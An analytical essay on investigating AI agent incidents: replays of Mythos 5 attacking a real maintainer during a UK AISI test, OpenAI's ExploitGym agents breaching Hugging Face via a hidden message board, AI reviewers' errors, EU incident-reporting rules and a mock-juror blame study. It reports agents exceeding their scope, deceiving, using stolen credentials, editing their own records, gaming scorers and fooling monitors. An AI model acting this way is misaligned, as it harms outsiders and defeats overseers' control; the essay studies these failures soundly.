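The model then continued for up to 50 turns. Another AI system made up the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet. In Shah's terms, the researchers edited the history instead of resampling a step.

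The edits made no difference to the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, even though it could recognise the problem. When the researchers asked it directly, about four edits were enough, on average, for it to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling the agent not to attack these people and to undo anything it had already done to them. The attack continued in 3 of 25 runs. With samples this small, the true rate could be as low as about 87% without the added section and anywhere from 4% to 30% with it, but chance can't explain a difference this large.

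A direct order mostly stopped the attack, but the statement that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, already one of the 16 edits, had not. The researchers only added the order on top of the other edits, so we don't know what it would have done alone. The summary also still listed ways to continue the attack among the agent's next steps, so the agent may have persisted partly because it was following what looked like its own plan, although ideally it would drop such a plan after reading the rest.

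Mythos 5 had already acted against the maintainer by the point where the replays begin, so they test whether it would stop and give much less evidence about whether it would have started. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

This is also a real example of a mistake that resampling would miss. From the summary with all 16 edits, the agent continued the attack every time, so redrawing its next action would have shown no effect. Swapping the model changed the result. Järviniemi and colleagues ran ten models 225 times each, with varying numbers of edits, and 42% of the runs continued the attack. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never continued it. Many models in the same position would have stopped, which is the best evidence from the replays that something about Mythos 5 contributed to the outcome.

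### A belief that grew as the attack went on

If telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer was real didn't stop the attack, its belief that the maintainer was simulated looks more like an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it gave more invalid reasons for saying no than the other models did. For example, 90% of its answers cited a file that the project kept for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have one too. All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that would have made the attack acceptable.

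As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. It could have been learning something new, so the researchers used an AI judge to check. They gave Opus 5 the agent's commands and the results, but not the agent's reasoning, and asked whether the results were evidence of a connection between the maintainer and the exercise. The judge found evidence against a connection in 18 of 25 runs, no evidence either way in 6, and evidence for a connection in 1.

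Leaving out the reasoning was a sensible precaution. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in a separate incident, one of its automated monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's reasoning made it sound legitimate. A judge has good cause to read an agent's reasoning to determine what the agent believed, but that reasoning can mislead the judge about what the evidence showed, in much the same way as the PocketOS agent's apology.

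### The model or the test

The institute made this possible by giving the agents internet access and turning off the filters that normally block hacking. XenoSpectrum reports that the instructions for some challenges also mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs where it got these faulty instructions. According to Cyber Daily, the institute thinks challenges with no apparent solution pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions. The institute also said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told to leave outsiders alone.

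In August, the institute acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". UK AISI's October post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), argues that test environments have to prevent harm however the models behave, but that alignment failures, in which a model does not reliably act as intended, also contributed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, points out that internet access was deliberately enabled and that Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. But Anthropic didn't use this to excuse the model, whose conduct it called "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic had already said in August that both security controls and model behaviour had failed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic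 Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

The two organisations disagree more about why newer models attack less. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. The institute says it can't rule out that the newer models recognise when someone is testing their alignment. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. However, eWeek describes an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs. The scenarios and definitions presumably differed, but a gap this large is a good reason not to treat any of these rates as a fixed property of the model.

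The replays can't tell us how much of the incident to attribute to the model and how much to the test, because every replay kept the test as it was. The institute would have to vary both. Four versions would be enough for a Shapley calculation, with each of two models tested under each of two set-ups, but the result would depend heavily on the alternative set-up. Suppose that Mythos 5 always attacks under the original set-up and that a safer model never does:

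| Alternative set-up | Effect of changing only the set-up | Credit for the set-up | Credit for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet access | 100 points | 50 | 50 |
| Corrected instructions | 20 points (invented) | 10 | 90 |

If the alternative is a test without internet access, the test gets half the credit, because no model could then have reached the maintainer. If the alternative is only to correct the instructions, it gets a tenth. Both calculations are right for the same incident. Choosing between them requires deciding which set-up the institute should have used, which is a question about norms that reruns can't answer.

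### What it would take to rerun PocketOS

A reviewer of the PocketOS deletion would face the same choice for a single step. If the agent had asked a person before deleting anything, the database would very probably have survived. If it had deleted the volume with a narrower token, the data might still have been lost. These alternatives suggest opposite conclusions about whether the agent's behaviour mattered, so the reviewer should state which one they used along with the result.

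The environment has also changed since April. Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours, so a rerun against the current service would leave the database recoverable and make the agent look fairly harmless. The reviewer would need a copy of the service as it was on the day of the deletion. Shah's method doesn't cover real tools with lasting effects, which is a sensible limit because 200 reruns could repeatedly delete a production database.

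An agent may detect that it is running in a simulated copy of the environment. In the institute's 100 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. The researchers left the model out of their main replay results because they couldn't be confident it would behave the same way in a real environment.

The reviewer also needs the same model. Companies retire and update models, and even an unchanged model on a provider's shared computers can give different answers, even with randomness turned off. Shah's software therefore reports how often the agent repeats its original actions when nothing has changed. A model running on the reviewer's own machine with a fixed random seed can repeat them exactly, but that doesn't help if the incident involved a commercial model. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's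 Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so most outsiders couldn't repeat the institute's experiment. The institute also had access to the model's full reasoning, and its agreement with Anthropic let only a few researchers on each side analyse the unredacted transcripts.

Rerunning also takes a lot of computation. The 225 replays per model, at up to 50 turns each, come to as many as 11,250 turns to examine one moment in one run. A company could reasonably save this for serious incidents and use an AI judge to pick the two or three steps worth testing. But it has to prepare before anything goes wrong, because it can't rerun an incident unless it has kept the full message history, the tool descriptions, the model version and a snapshot of the systems the agent could reach.

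## The Hugging Face incident: AI agents reviewing other agents' records

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They could not rerun the incident because OpenAI had locked away the main model involved, so they had to work from the records. The records were far too long for anyone to read in the time available, so the investigators left most of the analysis to AI agents, which made several serious mistakes.

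OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to use a specified security flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of hidden data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. But on 8 July some of them began leaving messages for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents also altered parts of their own records, though every alteration the investigators found was a small test.

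Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they no longer needed the answers to their test. But they believed that an AI scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They called this scorer "causal" because it would check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

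### Three visits to OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

On the first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators had an AI agent trace a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Most of the agents that had written about the attack were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, it supplied transcripts for nearly every agent that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

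The fuller record also showed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name and not, as the investigators had thought, a stage in one of the agents' projects. The name usually referred to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. A reviewer with only the earlier transcripts could have missed one of the most important participants.

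GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. For each behaviour of interest, such as deceiving humans, the investigators had Sol go through every transcript, list the relevant entries and rate their importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators ran twelve of these searches on the full set of transcripts. In all, they used about $400,000 worth of Sol usage, which OpenAI provided free. The AI reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from three of the searches.

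### What the AI reviewers got wrong

Some of the errors were simple. One AI reviewer left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real.

The reviewers also missed things that were in the record. The first search for deception overlooked the altered transcripts. A later search specifically for them found 96 but missed several, including one from the agent that had started the message board. When a reviewer tried to find out who wrote 15 messages about the attack, it found three of the writers in the transcripts it had. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six.

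The results were better on questions whose answers could be checked. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators and their AI reviewers developed a way to estimate the times from clues, such as an agent looking up the date. When they tested it on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by roughly nine hours. On the final set of transcripts, the reviewers linked 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a particular agent.

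Motives are much harder to check. To find out why agents joined the attack, Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It then judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect these labels carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

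OpenAI's report, by contrast, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The investigators' explanation seems better, because the agents could already produce the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no solution. But the exact split between the two motives is only as reliable as Sol's judgment.

### Whose approval counts?

The investigators also found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In their main example, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as something harmless. Nobody merged the code. The first AI reviewer's account of the episode was misleading because it didn't clearly say that the submission was malicious and deceptive.

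The investigators then had a second AI reviewer look at the same behaviour. It said the first reviewer might have overstated the problem. It argued that the agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board and that, for all the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved too.

The second reviewer excused the submission on two separate grounds, that the agent believed it had the owner's approval and that other agents had approved. If the agent did believe this, it would deserve less blame. But the belief is very unlikely, because the agent was using stolen credentials and had disguised what the code was for, and the reviewer had this evidence. The other agents may well have approved, but their approval excuses the submission only if they had some right to approve changes to Hugging Face's code.

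| Source of the rule | What the rule required | Did the agent comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Permission to use an account and change private code | No |
| OpenAI's task instructions | Use only the specified flaw in the assigned program | No |
| Other agents on the board | Get the board's approval | Yes, according to the second reviewer |

A judge that applies the first or second rule finds a serious breach, while one that applies the third finds that the agent behaved properly. Since people tend to name whatever departed from a norm as the cause, a judge that copies people could give opposite causal verdicts depending on which rule it uses. Under the third, it might name the leaked credentials as the cause instead of the submission. The but-for test's verdict doesn't depend on which rule the judge uses. If the agent would not have gone ahead without the board's approval, the approval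 was also a cause, but that makes the submission no less of one.

Benni, the gardener in HCR-Reasoner's fertiliser story, also broke one rule while following another, but he didn't know he was using the wrong chemical. The attacking agents often knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", but carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". The second reviewer's excuse is very close to this agent's own.

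The board's rules sometimes restrained agents too. One agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from an email account it had reached through a hacked system. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email also appears to have found the stolen credentials used in the attack. A judge that went by the board's rules would view both agents favorably.

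The prompt for an AI judge should therefore specify whose rules apply. In this case, it would make sense to start with Hugging Face's rules about its own systems and then consider OpenAI's instructions. The judge could use messages from other agents as evidence of what an agent knew or why it acted, but not as permission.

Lenient readings can be right. When another agent looked for a "less suspicious" way of doing something, an AI reviewer argued that the agent was worried about filtering software, not about a person. A human can check this factual claim against the transcript.

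### A reviewer that had taken part

Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents involved. The rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The investigators could not rule out that Sol lied to them or deliberately misled them. They worried that reading about agents working together against the rules might make Sol more likely to do the same. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have detected any.

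Sol could have been lenient without intending to deceive. It may have favoured agents that resembled it, or it may favour the writer of any transcript it reads. The second explanation is slightly more likely, because most of the agents it reviewed ran on a different model, though also one from OpenAI. A company could test this by planting misconduct in some transcripts, giving them to both Sol and another developer's model, and comparing how plainly each reports it. That would have been difficult here, since OpenAI presumably would not have wanted a competitor's model to read an unreleased model's private reasoning.

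The human investigators acknowledge that they were not entirely independent either. OpenAI did not pay them, but it set the dates they could examine, limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, commented on their drafts and could remove confidential information. The investigators knew that their report might make AI companies less willing to invite outsiders in, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes. One reader of the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

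Despite these problems, the investigators had no realistic alternative to AI reviewers. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short chunks of text that models read. If the average was two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours to read them, or roughly 65 working years. Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

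They also got somewhat better results by changing their prompts, but they believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation".

### Five explanations of the attack

The two reports contain evidence for at least five explanations of the attack. The outside investigators could examine only two of them.

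| Explanation | Main evidence | Within the outside review? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' choices | Over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined | Yes |
| Impossible tasks | Agents on the board mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved | Yes |
| Failed isolation | Agents reached one another and the internet through a shared service | No |
| Missing monitoring | OpenAI's newer monitoring would have raised an alarm before the breach | No |
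| Training | Rule-breaking increased during training, and some of it earned rewards | No |

These explanations cover different parts of the incident. Impossible tasks help explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, and training helps explain why they were willing to break rules. They got out because the isolation failed, and nobody stopped them because monitoring was missing. As at PocketOS, several of these factors could each have been necessary for the incident to happen.

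The evidence about impossible tasks is unusually good. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The same models worked on both kinds of task, so differences between models are unlikely to explain the gap.

But an unsolvable task was not enough to make an agent use the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread the tasks evenly, more than 4,000 agents had one that no model had ever solved, while only about 1,200 agents used the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the longer it let them work.

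The agents' own choices mattered too. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one decided that it was malicious and refused to take part. A few considered alerting a human, but none of them did. This is evidence of how the agents behaved in this situation, but not of where the behaviour came from.

The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer was probably another but-for cause. If they had known that OpenAI would accept any correct flag, they could have submitted one on the first night and would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face. But reassuring agents that they can cheat safely would be a bad way to prevent attacks, which is another reason for a review to list causes and remedies separately.

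### OpenAI's account

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time and messages that led other agents to abandon their original goals. Elsewhere in the report, it acknowledges that there were failures of isolation and monitoring, and that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

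Several parts of the combination had happened before, though the combination itself may have been rare. Agents in training runs were leaving messages for one another by 12 May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents later overloaded the shared service, and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. A new message board appeared the next day.

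OpenAI says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But that alert would have prevented the attack only if someone had acted on it, and the staff who received the June alert let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an experiment if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. That rule makes it more plausible that monitoring would have prevented the attack.

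Stopping the June run would not necessarily have been enough either, because the attack came from runs that started in July. It would have helped if OpenAI had also kept the tests off until it understood the message board. When the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the board was. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that different teams each saw part of the problem. For example, researchers could see odd behaviour in a transcript, while engineers saw a service that had stopped working, so repairing it looked like a return to normal.

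OpenAI's account of training suggests that its methods partly shaped the agents' choices. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly explored systems outside their tasks. Training sometimes rewarded this, as when an agent received credit for copying a hidden reference answer. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and thinks they carried this habit over to improvised message boards.

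This explanation is plausible, but a rise during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused it. METR has called for experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would apply the idea of counterfactual replay to training, though retraining a large model would presumably cost much more than replaying a single run.

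### What the agreed questions left out

The outside investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six covered the models, their instructions, and the agents' actions and reasoning. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

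The decision of 27 June shows how much this can matter. It fell within the agreed dates of 26 June to 13 July, but the question about events covered only "key actions taken by the relevant agents". The investigators' timeline goes from 26 June to 4 July without mentioning the alert or the advice to continue. They had not seen OpenAI's report, which describes both, before they published.

Wijk and colleagues state these limits clearly. But an AI judge that received only their report would probably attribute the incident to the agents and the benchmark, because it would have detailed evidence about them and very little about OpenAI's decisions. The other three explanations rest mainly on OpenAI's account of its own conduct, and OpenAI has an interest in how people see those explanations.

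Critics had been making a related complaint since OpenAI first disclosed the incident. Lawfare pointed out that the disclosure described models capable enough to escape rather than negligence or a badly configured test environment. The social scientist Hannes Cools told WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that presenting the attack as an AI acting on its own deflects some criticism from the company. Singh, writing after both reports were published, argues that talk of agents "going rogue" treats their autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible.

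Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking experiments give some support to this concern, since participants saw the developer as a major cause once the story mentioned its poor testing. Readers can't make that judgment if the story leaves the developer out. The investigators' report on Hugging Face names individual agents and quotes their thoughts, while OpenAI's report refers to the employees who let the June run continue only as "on-call response staff".

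The agents' behaviour still matters despite the company's failures. Cotra told Axios that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will soon be better at finding holes. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software from its products. OpenAI can cite this as evidence that its products are safer than the test was, but it also lets critics argue that running the test without those protections was a cause of the attack.

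Singh concludes that outside evaluators need authority to examine company decisions as well as agents. They would also need better records of those decisions. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. Another critique, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that the company's report quotes almost none of its models' reasoning and none of its employees'.

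Without knowing the employees' reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the advice of 27 June was careless or sensible given what the staff knew, and hindsight makes it easy to assume it was careless. A company could keep a short note of why someone allowed a run to continue, alongside any agent logs the law requires.

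## From causal finding to accountability: European reporting rules and mock jurors

OpenAI told both the public and European regulators about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, but that future incidents may not be. Under the Act, a company's duty to report depends partly on what caused the harm, so a review that finds a causal link can start a legal deadline. If the review misses the link, the report can be delayed.

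### What counts as a serious incident

The legal definition appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
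- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters because AI systems often cause harm through people's actions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot. This counts as indirect harm even though the doctor made the final mistake.

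The draft counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened otherwise. This is the but-for test applied to the harm's "concrete form", which presumably includes when and how it happened. If a cleanup script would have deleted the same database a minute after an agent did, the agent's command was still necessary for the loss at that minute, so the draft's test counts it as a cause without needing Halpern's more complicated definition. The test would still fail to identify a cause if the agent and the script both deleted the database at the same moment.

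The draft then narrows the test by excluding incidents due to a user's "wrong, unexpected use" or unexpected errors. If the doctor had also skipped a required check, the provider could argue that the doctor's error was unexpected and that the incident therefore didn't need to be reported. An AI judge that picks causes as people do would support this argument, because it would tend to name whoever broke a rule as the cause. But the definition only requires that the AI system contributed, so a judge should not be looking for *the* cause at this stage. Whether the doctor's error was unexpected is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

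### Who must report, and by when

The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk AI system and supplies it under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report to the authorities of the country where the incident happened as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". It must also meet final deadlines, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) becomes aware of the incident.

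| Type of incident | When the provider must report | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | Once a causal link is established or reasonably likely | 15 days |
| A death | Once the provider or deployer establishes or suspects a causal link | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach that harms people across several countries | Immediately | 2 days |

A provider that doesn't have all the facts can file an incomplete report first. The European Commission's draft would give deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about an incident. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

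The provider also investigates the incident, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. The authorities have seven days from the notification to take measures, and the provider must cooperate with them. But the provider does the first causal analysis, and it has an obvious interest in the result because its product may have caused the harm.

Until the provider has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include software updates to the components involved and changes to log files. Rerunning a copy of an agent should therefore be acceptable, but patching the live agent or letting new logs overwrite the old ones may not be.

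### How a judge's threshold can delay a report

Suppose a hospital learns on day 0 that a patient suffered serious harm after a system classified them as low risk. The provider asks an AI judge how likely it is that a correct classification would have prevented the harm, and repeats the question as evidence arrives. The estimates here are invented.

| Day | New evidence | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
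| 1 | The system's log | 30% |
| 4 | The doctor's notes, which mention the low score | 60% |
| 12 | An outside medical opinion | 85% |
| 20 | Records of similar patients | 96% |

A provider that treats 50% as a reasonable likelihood reports on day 4. One that waits for 80% reports on day 12, and one that waits for 95% reports on day 20, five days late.

The 15-day deadline is supposed to prevent such delays, but it starts only when somebody becomes aware of a *serious incident*, and an event counts as one only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider whose judge kept answering "no" could argue that it had never become aware of a serious incident. An authority that saw the 60% estimate from day 4 would probably reject this argument, but the estimate would not be available if the provider had kept only yes-or-no verdicts.

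Article 73 does not give a percentage for "reasonable likelihood". The draft's wording is garbled but seems to mean "more probable than not". If the patient had died, suspicion would be enough, and the 30% estimate on day 1 might already require a report, so no single threshold is right for both cases. Because providers can file incomplete reports, an unnecessary early report probably does less harm than a missed one. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold for reporting well below the threshold for concluding that someone was at fault.

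### When the rules apply

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft for comment on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft on its website in August 2026.

The duty's start date is also somewhat unclear. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which regulate high-risk systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its start date of 2 August 2026, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, appears unchanged.

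But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the most natural reading is that it has been in force since August but will have little practical effect until December 2027.

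Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). This duty is more relevant to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A coding agent that deletes a car-rental database, as happened at PocketOS, would probably not count as high-risk.

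### Mock jurors divide the fault

A report requires only that the AI system contributed to the harm. If the victim sues, someone must also decide how much each party should pay, and in the United States that is often a jury. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how jurors might do this when one party is an AI that cannot pay.

The participants were 199 people in the US, recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Before starting, each had to pass a test on what counts as legal fault. An act counted as fault if it showed a lack of reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four stories, and in every story the victim lost $100,000.

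- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan clones an influencer's voice and shares the recordings, and a scammer uses one to trick her husband.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet and a friend's advice to fast.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for other users.
- **Data loss:** An AI deletes a shop's records while trying to speed up a restaurant's website.

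In the data-loss story, the shop owner manages a server that both businesses share and has ignored two emails recommending backups and clear labels. The restaurant owner gives the AI the password without mentioning the shop's data. The AI finds the server full, assumes orders more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without asking.

The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the AI and its deployer (in these stories, the company that built the AI and made it available). Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In a final round, the jurors learned how the law bases payments on fault, and a calculator showed how their percentages would affect each party financially.

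In the first round, 36% of jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. They did so in 40% of answers about the leaked manuscript and 37% about the data loss, but in only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the weight-loss plan, where the researchers had removed the deployer's product from the causes of the harm. Jurors who attributed more of a mind to everyday AI systems gave the AI only slightly more fault, and the difference could be due to chance.

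Some jurors treated the AI as separate from the company behind it. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss and put no separate blame on the company because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but pointed out that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

### Where the AI's share went

Nguyen and colleagues compared the jurors' second answers with two benchmarks. Under the first, the deployer takes over the AI's whole share. Under the second, the three remaining parties keep their relative sizes. If the AI's share was a, each party's new share is then

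new share = old share × 100 / (100 − a)

In the first round, three jurors each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They responded very differently after the AI was removed.

| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Benchmark: shares grow in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% |
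| Juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Juror C is the most surprising, because this juror assigned the deployer less fault than before even though there was more fault to divide among the three parties.

Nguyen and colleagues call a shift of fault from the AI to the victim or the user "blame leakage." By the first benchmark, it happened in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). By the second, it happened in 26 of 95 (27%). The second count leaves out two answers because they had given the AI all the fault.

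The 73% includes people like Juror B, who only scaled up the earlier shares. That scaling is leakage only if the deployer should answer for everything its AI does. One argument that it should is that employers answer for their employees. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer above the 60% threshold at which it could be required to pay all the damages. But when one party can't pay, American courts and statutes also often divide its share among the others in proportion to their fault, so Juror B's approach has legal support too.

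The choice of benchmark matters most when a juror blames the AI but not the company that deployed it. For the juror who gave the AI 65% and the company nothing, the company would owe $65,000 of the $100,000 loss under the first benchmark and nothing under the second, which scales up the company's own share of zero.

The 27% figure is better evidence that people shift blame away from deployers, but it may be somewhat too high. People sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again, and the study had no control group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still included. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this problem by showing jurors their earlier answers and ignoring very small changes.

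The differences between the three jurors would greatly change how much money the leaked manuscript's author could recover. The next table shows these amounts if the user had no money and only the deployer could pay.

| Rule | Juror A | Juror B | Juror C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| A defendant with 51% or more may have to pay for the other | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
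| A defendant with any fault may have to pay for the other | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
| A victim with any fault gets nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend the third rule, known as joint and several liability, for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. It would protect victims when blame leaks to a user who can't pay, but not when blame leaks to the victim, which is why Juror C's author still gets $15,000 less than Juror A's. By the first benchmark, blame leaked only to the victim in 23 of the 97 answers. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule could be expensive for small AI companies.

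### Do jurors adjust their findings to the cut-offs?

Under rules like these, one percentage point can matter a great deal. If the victim is 10% at fault and the 51% rule applies, a deployer with 50% of the fault owes at most $50,000, while one with 51% may owe $90,000. So jurors who sympathise with a victim might be tempted to adjust their percentages.

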